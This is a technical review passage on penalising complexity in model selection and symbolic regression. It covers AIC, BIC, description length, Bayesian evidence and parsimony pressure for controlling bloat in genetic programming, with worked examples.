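B scores better than A by about 12.3 on fit alone. AIC adds a penalty of 6 for B's three extra constants, which leaves B ahead by 6.3. The BIC penalty is 13.8, which puts A ahead by 1.6. That is weak support for A, since it corresponds to odds of only about 2.2 to 1. If B's RSS were 50, its lead on fit would shrink to 3.9, and A would score better under both criteria.

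The criteria disagree because AIC estimates which model will predict better, while BIC estimates which is more probable, assuming the candidates were equally likely before seeing the data. When a search adds one useless constant to a correct model, AIC accepts the addition about 16% of the time, however much data there is. BIC accepts it about 3% of the time with 100 measurements and 0.2% with 10,000. Because BIC is stricter, it also rejects weak but real effects that would have improved predictions.

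### How noise and data set the weight

If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, both criteria amount to minimising $\text{RSS} + \lambda k$, where $\lambda = 2\sigma^2$ for AIC and $\lambda = \sigma^2\ln n$ for BIC. In the example $\sigma^2$ is about 0.5, so to justify its inclusion an extra constant must lower the RSS by about 1 under AIC and 2.3 under BIC. Model B's three extra constants lower it by 6 in total, or 2 each, which is enough for AIC but not for BIC. If Model B's RSS were 50, they would lower it by only 0.67 each, too little for either criterion.

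A weight chosen by hand does not adapt in this way. Suppose a designer minimises the mean squared error plus 0.03 per constant. The mean errors of A and B are 0.52 and 0.46, so B's error is 0.06 lower, but its extra constants add 0.09 and A wins. If both means stayed the same with 10,000 measurements, A would still win, although BIC would then favour B by almost 1,200. Changing units can also reverse the result. Converting measurements from metres to centimetres makes every squared error 10,000 times as large, so a penalty of 0.03 per constant no longer matters.

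The derived weights depend on the noise level. As $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, so does $\lambda$, and the penalty does little more than break ties. A search for a large combinatorial object, or for a program that passes a fixed set of tests, has no measurement noise, so its designer has to base the weight on something else, such as how long the program takes to run or to read.

### Paying for complexity in bits

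The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 and Peter Grünwald later set out in a standard textbook, treats model selection as data compression. Imagine sending the measurements to someone who already has the inputs. A two-part code first describes the model and then the errors that remain once the receiver has used it. The best model gives the shortest total message,

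$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D\mid H),$$

where $H$ is the model. With an efficient code, the errors take $-\ln\hat L$ nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Fit and complexity are now in the same units, so there is no separate weight to choose.

The sender has to write out the digits of each constant, which lengthens the message, and extra digits are wasted when the data cannot distinguish one value from the next. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) derives how finely to round. Rounding a constant to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$ worsens the fit by an average of $I\Delta^2/24$, where $I$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as the constant moves away from its best value. Finer rounding needs more digits, which adds $-\ln\Delta$ to the message. The total is smallest at $\Delta = \sqrt{12/I}$. Since $I$ grows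 in proportion to $n$, the best spacing shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and each constant adds $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats plus an amount that does not depend on $n$.

This is the same penalty as BIC's. It is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, for 100 measurements, and each fourfold increase in the data adds one bit. The two penalties agree because an efficient code uses $-\ln p$ nats to identify a model with prior probability $p$. The model with the shortest description is therefore also the most probable, provided the code corresponds to the prior.

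The most general measure of this kind is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. No algorithm can compute it for every dataset. If one could, a short program could use that algorithm to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be that high. Practical methods avoid the problem by choosing a limited language, such as formulas built from a few operators, and measuring length in that language.

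### What a count of constants misses

AIC and BIC treat two formulas with the same number of constants as equally complex, even if one has many more operators. Bartlett and colleagues therefore consider them suitable for fitting constants but not for symbolic regression, where the search also chooses the formula's form. In extreme cases, a formula with a single constant can fit any set of points.

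Counting constants can also mislead when some are redundant. Suppose accurate measurements show a resistance of 60 ohms, which could come from a single resistor or from three in series. If every resistor has a uniform prior from 0 to 100 ohms, the prior density at 60 ohms for the total of the three is 0.18 times that for the single resistor. The evidence therefore favours the single resistor by about 5.6 to 1, however many measurements there are. BIC puts the odds at 100 to 1 with 100 measurements and 10,000 to 1 with 10,000, because it assumes that the data determine all three resistances when they determine only the sum. If each of the three resistors instead had a range of 0 to 33.3 ohms, the evidence would favour the three in series by 2 to 1.

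As Lotfi and colleagues point out, the evidence depends on what a model can do, not on how many parts it uses to do it. It therefore does not reliably penalise redundant components. That penalty has to come from a prior that makes longer forms less probable, or from a code in which the sender must describe every part.

A search over forms also has more chances to accept a useless term by luck. Suppose it tries 100 useless terms, one at a time, on 100 measurements. BIC accepts each with a probability of about 3%, so if the trials are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 96%. Naming one term out of 100 equally likely ones takes $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. If the search adds this to the penalty, the chance falls to 2%. Bartlett and colleagues found 134,234 distinct formulas with up to 10 nodes, in one variable and using a small set of operators. Singling out one of them takes 11.8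 nats, about the same as the BIC penalty for five constants with 100 measurements.

Suppose that in the earlier example A has 9 nodes and B has 15, and each node can be any of eight symbols. B's form then takes $6\ln 8 = 12.5$ nats more to describe than A's, and its constants take another 6.9. B's RSS would have to fall from 46 to about 35 for B to have the shorter description.

Comparing formulas without a complexity penalty is not neutral. Long formulas far outnumber short ones, so treating all formulas as equally plausible amounts to assuming that the truth is probably complex, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo observe.

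### Description lengths for whole formulas

Bartlett and colleagues score a formula whose tree has $m$ nodes and uses $q$ different symbols by

$$L = -\ln\hat L + m\ln q + \sum_i\left(\tfrac12\ln I_i + \ln|\theta_i| - \tfrac12\ln 3\right),$$

with a small extra charge for any whole numbers in the formula. The second term pays for the form, and the sum pays for the constants. Their program does not evolve formulas. It generates every formula up to a size limit, fits the constants, and ranks the results. Up to 10 nodes there are 5.2 million valid trees, an average of about 39 ways of writing each distinct formula.

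They applied this to 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate at different times. In the table, $x$ is 1 plus the redshift, which is larger for earlier times, and each formula gives the square of the expansion rate. All costs are in nats.

| Formula | Errors | Form | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0x^2$ (shortest description) | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$ (standard cosmology) | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
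| $\theta_0+\theta_1x^{\theta_2}$ (more general version) | 7.27 | 11.27 | 6.52 | 25.06 |

The standard formula fits better than $\theta_0x^2$ by about 1 nat, but its form takes 7 more nats to describe. BIC would also rank $\theta_0x^2$ higher, but by only 0.65 nats, so most of the difference in description length comes from the form. In total, 38 formulas had shorter descriptions than the standard one, and 36 did on a separate set of 1,590 supernovae. Ranking by fit alone would have placed the standard formula lower still, because 201 formulas fitted the supernovae better than even its more general version. The five best fits all had 9 or 10 nodes.

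These rankings are not evidence against standard cosmology, because when data are few or noisy, the formula with the shortest description may be simpler than the true one. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated data from the standard formula, that formula needed about 1,000 measurements with today's errors of around 20% to have the shortest description. Halving the errors reduced this to a few hundred measurements, and with errors of 5%, ten were enough.

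A poor result from an exhaustive search cannot be due to bad luck in the search. On 100,000 noise-free points from a standard benchmark, the program found $\theta_1\theta_0^{x^2}$ with constants that match the bell curve of the normal distribution to about eight decimal places. The other programs in the comparison fit the data equally well with the smallest formulas but typically did worse as size increased. The comparison used squared error because without noise there is no likelihood to include in a description length. The method is limited to small formulas, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with size.

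Larger searches can still use the score. The symbolic regression program Operon came fourth in a 2022 competition with accurate but extremely complex formulas. *GECCO2022 symbolic regression competition* (2023) describes an attempt to choose simpler ones by description length. According to *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), exhaustive searches with this score have found formulas that beat well-known ones for the dynamics of galaxies and for the rapid expansion of the very early universe.

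### A prior from published formulas

The Bayesian machine scientist, which Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and others introduced in 2020, charges for form through a prior. The probability of formula $m$ before seeing any data is proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\sum_o\left(\alpha_o n_o + \beta_o n_o^2\right)\right],$$

where $n_o$ is the number of times operator $o$ appears. Its creators chose the numbers $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_o$ so that formulas drawn from the prior use operators about as often as real ones do. Their sample of real formulas, according to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), was 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. A common operator such as addition is therefore cheaper than a rare one.

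Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the program with PySR, a popular evolutionary tool, on data that consisted of the constant 31 plus noise. They tried 10, 100 and 1,000 points at four noise levels. The Bayesian program identified a constant in all twelve cases, while PySR, with its default settings, always returned a more complex formula. They blame PySR's rule for choosing the final formula, which is based on how sharply the fit improves as formulas get larger. There is no smaller formula to compare the simplest one with, so the rule can never choose it. When the true formula was a sloping line, both programs recovered it at low noise. At high noise PySR overfitted badly, while the Bayesian program sometimes returned a formula that was too simple, though the resulting error was small compared with the noise.

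The test shows that one common rule fails on very easy problems, but not how the programs compare on hard ones. PySR users can also choose formulas by other rules. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that above a certain noise level, the true formula no longer has a shorter description than a trivial one, and no algorithm can identify it from the data alone.

The Bayesian approach also gives every formula a probability. In the example with 100 measurements, if A and B are the only candidates and start out equally plausible, BIC gives A a probability of about 69% and B 31%. Discarding B would hide considerable uncertainty, but a prediction can instead average the two models using these probabilities as weights. The aim in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is accordingly to draw formulas in proportion to their probability.

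### Searching by estimated length

AI Feynman 2.0, an earlier program, uses neural networks to detect symmetries in the data, which it then uses to break a problem into smaller ones. It also selects formulas by description length, but Bartlett and colleagues criticise its code for storing every constant to a fixed precision of $2^{-30}$. A constant of size 1 then takes about 30 bits, nine times the 3.3 bits that 100 measurements typically justify. This penalises formulas with fitted constants much more heavily than those with whole numbers or fractions.

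Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic regression via MDLformer-guided search*, use the term minimum description length more narrowly, to mean the number of symbols in the shortest formula that turns the inputs into the outputs. This count includes no penalty for errors or digits. Because no algorithm can compute it exactly, they trained a neural network, MDLformer, on about 131 million generated examples to estimate it from data. On test formulas averaging 25 symbols, the network's typical error was about 4 symbols.

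The estimate guides their search. To find $U(1-\cos(dk))$, for instance, the search can multiply $d$ by $k$, take the cosine, subtract that from 1 and multiply by $U$. Each correct step leaves a shorter formula to find, so the estimate falls. Squared error gives less guidance because it can rise after a correct step.

| Share of formulas recovered, averaged over four noise levels | MDLformer search | AI Feynman 2.0 |
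|---|---|---|
| 14 Strogatz problems | 66.8% | 15.3% |
| 119 Feynman problems | 33.9% | 27.2% |

Overall, Yu and colleagues' search recovered about 50 of the 133 formulas, compared with about 35 for AI Feynman 2.0, the best of the 16 programs they compared it with. AI Feynman 2.0 did better on noise-free Feynman problems, helped by rules that its designers based on those formulas. On 122 datasets with no known formula, the new search shared the top rank for accuracy and simplicity with three other programs, all of which use error to guide their search. The results support using length to guide a search, but they do not test how heavily to penalise each unit of length, because the search does not trade estimated length against fit at a fixed rate.

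### Does the answer depend on the prior?

Description length depends on the language used. A formula with a cube is shorter in a language that has a symbol for cubing. For general-purpose programming languages, the choice of language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This bound does not shrink for short formulas, and it can easily exceed the difference in description length between two of them.

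In practice the effect may be small or large. Bartlett and colleagues wrote the cube in the standard cosmological formula as $x \cdot x \cdot x$. Writing it as a power of 3 reduces the tree from 9 nodes to 7, but raises the formula's rank only from 39th to 38th on the expansion data and from 37th to 34th on the supernovae. Rankings are less stable when scores are close. In the example with 100 measurements, A leads B by 0.8 nats under BIC. Narrowing the prior range of each of B's three extra constants by a factor of 1.3 would add about 0.8 nats to B's log evidence and cancel the lead.

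Guimerà and Sales-Pardo reply that the prior's contribution is fixed while the data's contribution grows with every measurement, so with enough data the prior stops mattering, as long as it did not rule out the true formula. They also point out that using a prior makes the assumptions explicit. Their strongest claim is that no method can do better on average, but this holds only if the true formulas follow the distribution given by the prior. Equations named after people are a reasonable guide to what scientists write down, but may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar system. With 32 measurements, there may also be too little data to override the prior.

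Another option is to use part of the data to set the prior for the constants. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, describes the fractional Bayes factor, which sets the prior with a fraction $\gamma$ of the information in the data and scores the model on the rest. Each constant then adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\ln(1/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1/n$ this equals BIC's penalty, and A scores better in the example. With $\gamma = 1/10$ the penalty is only 1.15 nats, close to AIC's 1 nat, and B scores better. The user no longer has to specify a prior for the constants, but still has to choose $\gamma$.

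### When the evidence and prediction disagree

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence can be a poor guide to which model will predict best, even with a reasonable prior. They generated 100 noisy measurements from a sum of sine and cosine waves with frequencies from 1 to 9. One model included all nine frequencies and the other only the first three. The nine-frequency model matched the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. On average, the nine-frequency model predicted better from about 50 points onward, but the smaller model had higher evidence until there were 297.

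The reason is that the log evidence can be written as a sum of successive predictions:

$$\ln p(D\mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M).$$

The model predicts the first measurement from the prior alone, the second from the prior and the first measurement, and so on. A flexible model with a vague prior makes poor early predictions, and these count as much as the later ones, although a user who already has 100 measurements cares only about predicting the next one.

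In this case a better prior removed the conflict. The true coefficients had a typical size of $1/d^2$ at frequency $d$, or about 0.01 at frequency 9, but the prior put them at around 1 at every frequency. A nine-frequency model with the correct sizes in its prior did well with both few and many measurements. When the right sizes are unknown, Lotfi and colleagues suggest using the conditional evidence, which leaves out the early predictions. On predictions from the 85th measurement onward, the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 and the smaller one 11.45.

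They found a similar conflict in 25 neural networks for classifying images. Higher evidence went with higher accuracy on new images when the prior on the networks' weights was narrow, but with lower accuracy when it was wide. Nobody can compute the evidence exactly for networks of this size, and the approximation they used penalises large networks heavily, which may explain some of the reversal.

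An earlier paper by Fong and Holmes, *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, helps to explain the disagreement. Cross-validation repeats the held-out test with different parts of the data held back. Fong and Holmes proved that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validating with every possible held-out set of every size and averaging the results. This connects the evidence to prediction, but the average includes cases where the model was trained on almost no data.

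Defenders of the evidence also point to mathematical guarantees. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies to Lotfi and colleagues that theorems known as PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee good predictions on new data when the evidence is high and the Bayesian inference is correct, though it calls the debate "far from concluded". *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation in deep learning, reports that one such bound rises when researchers corrupt the training labels and correctly ranks three image datasets by difficulty. This is only a partial answer, because ranking datasets is a different task from choosing between two models on the same dataset. A guarantee also only limits how badly a model can do, so the model with the better guarantee may not predict better.

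A post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, questions how well the conditional evidence works in deep learning. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a search which optimises the conditional evidence can still overfit, as can one that optimises the score on an ordinary held-out test.

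## How is a penalty built into a search?

After choosing a penalty for complexity, a designer has to decide where to apply it. The penalty can be part of the reward, or part of the rule that picks parents from candidates the search has already scored. It can also limit what the search proposes, or be applied after the search has finished. The same four candidates can produce different winners depending on where the penalty is applied.

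| Candidate | Error | Components |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 5 |
| B | 0.080 | 9 |
| C | 0.079 | 21 |
| D | 0.079 | 34 |

Suppose that D is C with 13 redundant components added.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest error | C and D tie |
| Lowest error, with ties going to the smaller candidate | C |
| Lowest value of error + 0.001 × size | B |
| Lowest value of error + 0.01 × size | A |
| Lowest error among candidates with at most 20 components | B |
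| Pareto front | A, B and C |

### In the reward

The simplest kind of parsimony pressure subtracts a multiple of size from the reward, or adds it to the error if the search minimises error. B then wins for any penalty weight $\lambda$ between about 0.00008 and 0.005. The lower limit comes from C, which has 12 more components than B but only 0.001 less error, and the upper limit comes from A, which has four fewer components than B and 0.02 more error. A weight of about 0.0006 could be changed by a factor of seven in either direction and B would still win.

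The penalty's weight is harder to set in real searches. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *GP Theory and its Applications*, warn that programs still bloat wildly when the weight is too small, while too large a weight produces tiny, useless programs. Good values depend on the problem, the available functions and the search's other settings. The search also has to keep the original score, because the penalised score does not show whether a program has solved the problem.

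A reward can also multiply fit by a factor that shrinks with size. Durr, Köhn-Luque and colleagues (2026), in *FluxDisco*, search for the equations of systems such as epidemics and chemical reactions. The user knows which quantities turn into which, and the search looks for formulas for the rates. Its reward is

$$R = \eta^{C}\exp\left(-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\tau}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error summed over the system's variables, $C$ is complexity, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. The constant $\tau$ adjusts for the scale of the errors. With $\eta = 0.99$, each unit of complexity costs 1% of the reward.

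This looks different from an additive penalty but ranks candidates in the same way. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-\tau$ gives

$$-\tau\ln R = \text{MSE} + (-\tau\ln\eta)\,C,$$

so the product is equivalent to an additive penalty with $\lambda = -\tau\ln\eta$. If the errors of A to D are mean squared errors, $\eta = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$ give a $\lambda$ of about 0.001, and B wins again. The product does have a practical advantage in FluxDisco, where the search treats each reward as a fraction of a success. That requires values between 0 and 1, and subtracting a penalty could produce negative ones.

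The equivalence also shows that the penalty on complexity depends on $\tau$ as well as $\eta$. For most of their test systems, Durr and colleagues used $\eta = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.005$, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.00005. For the hardest one, a model of bacterial respiration, they raised $\eta$ to 0.995 to allow more complex formulas and $\tau$ to 0.05 to make the rewards larger. Together, these changes raise $\lambda$ to about 0.00025, so each added unit of complexity must reduce squared error by five times as much as before to increase the reward. Typical errors may also be larger on that system, in which case the penalty need not be harsher in practice.

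FluxDisco measures a formula's complexity by counting the operations and symbols needed to write it, so $x_0x_1 + c$ has a complexity of 5. Before counting, the program merges constants that a single constant could replace, such as the two in $c_0c_1x_0$. For a system with several rates, $C$ is the complexity of the longest formula, not the total. If the longest has a complexity of 5, changing another from $c_0x_0$ to $c_0x_0 + c$ therefore leaves $C$ unchanged.

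### Weights that change during the run

The right weight early in a search may be wrong later. In 1995, Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein proposed a weight that depends on how good the best program already is. Their search minimises error plus $\alpha$ times complexity, with

$$\alpha = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{N^2}\cdot\dfrac{E}{\hat C} & \text{if } E > \varepsilon,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{N^2}\cdot\dfrac{1}{E\,\hat C} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

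Here $N$ is the number of data points, $E$ is the error of the previous generation's best program, $\hat C$ is the predicted complexity of the next best program, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer will tolerate. While the error is above $\varepsilon$, the weight $\alpha$ is tiny and falls with the error, so the search concentrates on fit. Once the error falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, the weight jumps. With 100 data points, a predicted complexity of 20 and a tolerance of 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.0000004 when the error is 0.08 and 0.000125 when it is 0.04, about 300 times as large. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ instead of $\lambda$, which is often easier because $\varepsilon$ is in the units of the data. *GP Theory and its Applications* reports that Zhang and Mühlenbein showed some benefits from adjusting the weight, but that most implementations keep it constant.

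Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derive a weight from Price's theorem. By that theorem, if the reward is $f - cs$, where $f$ is fitness, $s$ is size and $c$ is the weight, the expected change in mean size is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,f) - c\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar f - c\,\bar s}.$$

This is zero when

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

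The search recalculates $c$ in every generation, because both the covariance and the variance change.

Three programs have sizes 5, 10 and 15 and fitnesses 1, 2 and 2. Without a penalty, selection raised their expected mean size from 10 to 11. The covariance of size and fitness is 5/3 and the variance of size is 50/3, so $c = 0.1$. Subtracting $c$ times size from each fitness gives penalised rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and therefore selection probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The expected mean size is then $1.25 + 5 + 3.75 = 10$, the same as before selection.

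The formula for $c$ also gives the slope of the best-fit line through a plot of fitness against size. Subtracting $cs$ removes that trend, so programs are compared by how far their fitness exceeds what is typical for their size. In the example, the middle program does best because it is as fit as the largest but smaller. Any positive $c$ favours the smaller of two equally fit programs, but the mean size keeps rising as long as $c$ is below $\operatorname{Cov}(s,f)/\operatorname{Var}(s)$.

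The same algebra can steer the mean. To change it by an expected amount $d$, the weight has to be

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,f) - d\bar f}{\operatorname{Var}(s) - d\bar s}.$$

In the example, $c$ must be 0.125 to shrink the mean from 10 to 9. The selection probabilities are then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which give a mean of 9. *GP Theory and its Applications* shows runs of 500 generations on the six-input multiplexer in which the average size followed several such targets. One was constant at 150 nodes, one rose by a node per generation, and one swung between 100 and 200 nodes. With the basic formula and no target, the average drifted a little but never grew out of control.

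The method controls average size but doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between size and fit. If the fitnesses in the example were 2, 2 and 1, $c$ would be −0.1 and the method would reward larger programs, since otherwise the average size would fall. A designer who only wants to prevent growth can set negative values of $c$ to zero. The method also resists useful growth as strongly as bloat unless the target size rises, so someone still has to decide how large the programs should be. The derivation assumes that programs are selected in proportion to their reward. In a tournament only the order of the rewards matters, so the same $c$ may not keep the average size steady.

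### In selection

Several methods leave the reward unchanged and consider size when choosing parents or survivors. Lexicographic parsimony pressure compares candidates on fit first and on size only if they tie. It needs no penalty weight and never sacrifices fit for smaller size. Among A to D, it discards the 13 redundant components of D but keeps the 12 components that C has and B lacks, although they improve fit very little.

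On problems with continuous scores, exact ties can be rare. If D's error were 0.0789999, D would win. Grouping similar errors strengthens the rule by creating more ties. Rounded to two decimal places, the errors of B, C and D are all 0.08, so B wins. The width of the groups then acts much like a penalty weight.

In a double tournament, candidates first compete on fit, and the winners then compete on size. Usually, the smaller of two winners becomes the parent with some probability above one half. For example, each fitness tournament might draw two of the four candidates at random, with repeats allowed and ties settled by chance, and the smaller winner might then become the parent 70% of the time.

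| Chance of becoming a parent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness tournament only | 6% | 19% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Double tournament | 9% | 24% | 39% | 28% |

The average size of a parent falls from 22.6 components to 20.4. D loses most, and even A, which has the worst fit, gains a little. The pressure towards smaller models is weak. It depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the units of error does not affect it.

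The Tarpeian method, which Poli introduced in 2003, gives zero fitness to a random share of the programs that are longer than average. These programs cannot become parents, and the search saves computing time by not running them. Of the programs of sizes 5, 10 and 15, only the largest is above average. If it scores zero, the expected mean size of the parents falls from 11 to 8.33. Zeroing it 37.5% of the time holds the mean at 10. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* describes how to set the method's parameters similarly during the run, so that the mean size either stays constant or follows a schedule.

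The method is crude. The average size of A to D is 17.25, and C and D are both above it, so they are equally likely to score zero although D is much larger. B is never at risk of a zero. If every program doubled in size, the same ones would still be above average, so the basic method slows growth but sets no upper limit.

Pareto selection treats fit and size as separate goals. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The search favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, and there can be several of these. The length control in LLM-Meta-SR is a variant of this method.

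A Pareto front can include candidates that would not win under any additive penalty. For example, nothing dominates a candidate E with an error of 0.0797 and 15 components, since B is less accurate and C is larger. But E beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 0.00005 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is above 0.00012, and no weight satisfies both conditions. A designer who wanted the most accurate formula with at most 15 components would choose E, and could find it on the front but not by trying different weights.

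The drawback is that the smallest candidate is always on the front, however badly it fits. A formula consisting of a single constant can stay there for the whole run. This keeps small building blocks available, but a search that picks parents evenly from the front may use many of its evaluations on candidates that fit too badly to be useful.

### In what the search may propose

A hard limit on size or depth is the oldest way to control growth. *GP Theory and its Applications* suggests setting the limit by estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%, and says to expect some trial and error. Langdon and Banzhaf's polynomial needs only 15 nodes, so the limit would be about 23 to 45 nodes. The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows how large a solution must be.

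A size limit saves memory and can also give a theoretical guarantee about performance on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on the scoring data. One part of the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted tree structures, and another with how strongly the predictions depend on the fitted constants. The logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the size limit, so a tighter limit gives a better guarantee, provided some permitted formula still fits. The paper describes parsimony pressure as an indirect way to get the same benefit, because it steers the search towards smaller structures without ruling out larger ones.

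The way a search enforces its limit affects which programs it produces. Many programs check each offspring and, if it is too big, put a copy of a parent into the next generation instead. Parents close to the limit have more oversized offspring, so they leave more exact copies of themselves. When most changes are harmful, this is an advantage, and the population fills with programs just inside the limit. Depth limits tend to produce bushy trees in which nearly every branch reaches the maximum depth, while size limits produce long, stringy ones. The designer can avoid favouring parents near the limit by giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero or by repeating the crossover, with the same parents or new ones.

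FluxDisco builds formulas step by step, so it limits the number of steps. After six steps, or twelve for the bacterial model, it may fill the remaining gaps only with variables and constants. An earlier system, Symbolic Physics Learner, gave a reward of zero to any formula still incomplete at the limit. Durr and colleagues argue that completing the formula is better, because otherwise a search with many operators rarely produces a complete formula and learns little from its attempts.

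Designers can also change the operations that produce new candidates. Size-fair crossover measures the branch it is about to remove and limits the size of the replacement. This directly counters removal bias, in which small useless branches are replaced by larger ones. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a piece of itself, and shrink mutation replaces it with a single variable or constant. None of these operations needs a penalty weight, but they can remove useful code as well as useless code, so selection still has to reject harmful cuts.

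When a language model writes the candidates, the prompt can ask for short ones. This acts before any candidate is evaluated and, unlike a random cut, can draw on the model's understanding of the code. But the model may exceed the requested length, as the programs in LLM-Meta-SR usually did. Unless the designer specifies it, the prompt also doesn't indicate how much a candidate's score must improve to justify extra length, such as a 31st line when the prompt asks for at most 30.

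### After the search

Finally, the designer can shorten the finished candidates or choose among them. Algebraic simplification and pruning (removing parts and checking the score again) could turn D into C, since D's extra components do nothing. Simplification that preserves the formula's behaviour cannot turn C into B, because C's extra components slightly change the predictions. Pruning can do so if the designer accepts a small loss of fit, which again means deciding how much fit to give up for a simpler formula.

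PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each size and shows the user the whole set. To pick one, it scores each formula by how much the logarithm of the error falls per added unit of size. B scores $\ln(0.100/0.080)/4 = 0.056$ and C scores $\ln(0.080/0.079)/12 = 0.001$, so the rule picks B. The rule needs no penalty weight, and changing the units of the error doesn't affect the scores because they use ratios of errors.

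PySR's rule selects the steepest step, which may not be the last worthwhile one. Suppose a true formula with 13 components lowered the error from 0.080 to 0.070. Its score would be 0.033, so the rule would still pick B, even if there were enough data to show clearly that the improvement was real. With that much data, a criterion such as BIC could favour the longer formula.

### Comparisons and proofs

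In one of the broader experimental comparisons, Sean Luke and Liviu Panait (2006) added each of nine methods of size control to a depth limit and tested the combinations on four standard genetic programming problems. They found that a depth limit combined with a method that penalises size generally works better than either alone. This makes sense because a depth limit rules out the deepest programs but doesn't favour smaller programs among those it allows. Four problems are too few to show which method would suit a new problem, especially since most of the methods have their own settings to tune.

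Mathematicians have also proved how long simple searches take with and without parsimony pressure. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) studies a search that keeps a single tree. At each step, the search inserts, deletes or relabels one or more randomly chosen leaves and keeps the new tree unless it scores lower. With lexicographic pressure, it also rejects a larger tree with the same score.

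Each leaf is a positive or a negative copy of one of $n$ variables. In the MAJORITY problem, a variable earns a point if it has at least one positive leaf and at least as many positive leaves as negative ones. In ORDER, it earns a point if its first leaf is positive. Neither problem involves computing anything, but both allow bloat because any variable can have useless extra leaves. The table gives the expected number of steps to a perfect score, ignoring constant factors. $T$ is the number of leaves in the starting tree, and $T_{\max}$ is the size of the largest tree the search keeps along the way.

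| Problem | With lexicographic pressure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | $T + n\log n$ | At most $nT_{\max}$ |
| MAJORITY | $T + n\log n$ | At least $T + n\log n$, at most $T\log T + n(\log n)^3$ |

The entries with pressure are exact apart from constant factors. Edits that only remove useless leaves are always kept, and the tree can grow only when the score improves, which can happen at most $n$ times. Without pressure, the bound for ORDER depends on how much the tree bloats, which nobody had proved a limit on. For MAJORITY, Doerr and colleagues did limit the effect of bloat. With 1,000 variables and a small starting tree, their upper bound without pressure is about 50 times the time with pressure, again ignoring constants.

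The true difference may be much smaller, in which case bloat on MAJORITY wastes space but adds little time. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), a survey, reports a conjecture, based on experiments, that the search without pressure also needs only about $T + n\log n$ steps. Doerr and colleagues proved it slower only for the case of a single variable, where it takes at least $T\log T$ steps, compared with $T$ for the search with pressure.

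The survey also covers a search that keeps a whole Pareto front. MAJORITY has only $n + 1$ possible scores, so the front contains at most $n + 1$ trees. The proof gives only an upper bound of $nT + n^2\log n$ steps, which is $n$ times the figure for the lexicographic search. Dividing the effort among up to $n + 1$ trees accounts for a factor of that size. Unlike the lexicographic search, the Pareto search also returns the smallest tree it has found for each score.

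Parsimony pressure can also make a search fail. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*. They changed MAJORITY so that a variable earns its point only if its positive leaves outnumber its negative ones by at least a fixed number $c$. Suppose $c = 2$ and a variable has no leaves. Adding one positive leaf makes the tree larger without raising the score, so the lexicographic rule rejects it before a second can be added. If each step makes only one edit, the search can get stuck forever. Allowing two edits per step helps little, because the chance of adding the right two leaves together is of the order of $1/n^2$, or one in a million for 1,000 variables. Without parsimony pressure, the first leaf can stay until the second is added, and in experiments the search solved the problem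 efficiently.

A second variant has the opposite result. A variable scores only if at least two thirds of its leaves are positive, and it then earns $2 - 2^{-m}$ points, where $m$ is the number of positive leaves minus the number of negative ones. One positive leaf earns 1.5 points, two earn 1.75 and three earn 1.875, so the score rewards size, though each extra positive leaf adds less than the one before. Kötzing and colleagues proved that the search solves this variant efficiently with parsimony pressure and fails without it, because of bloat.

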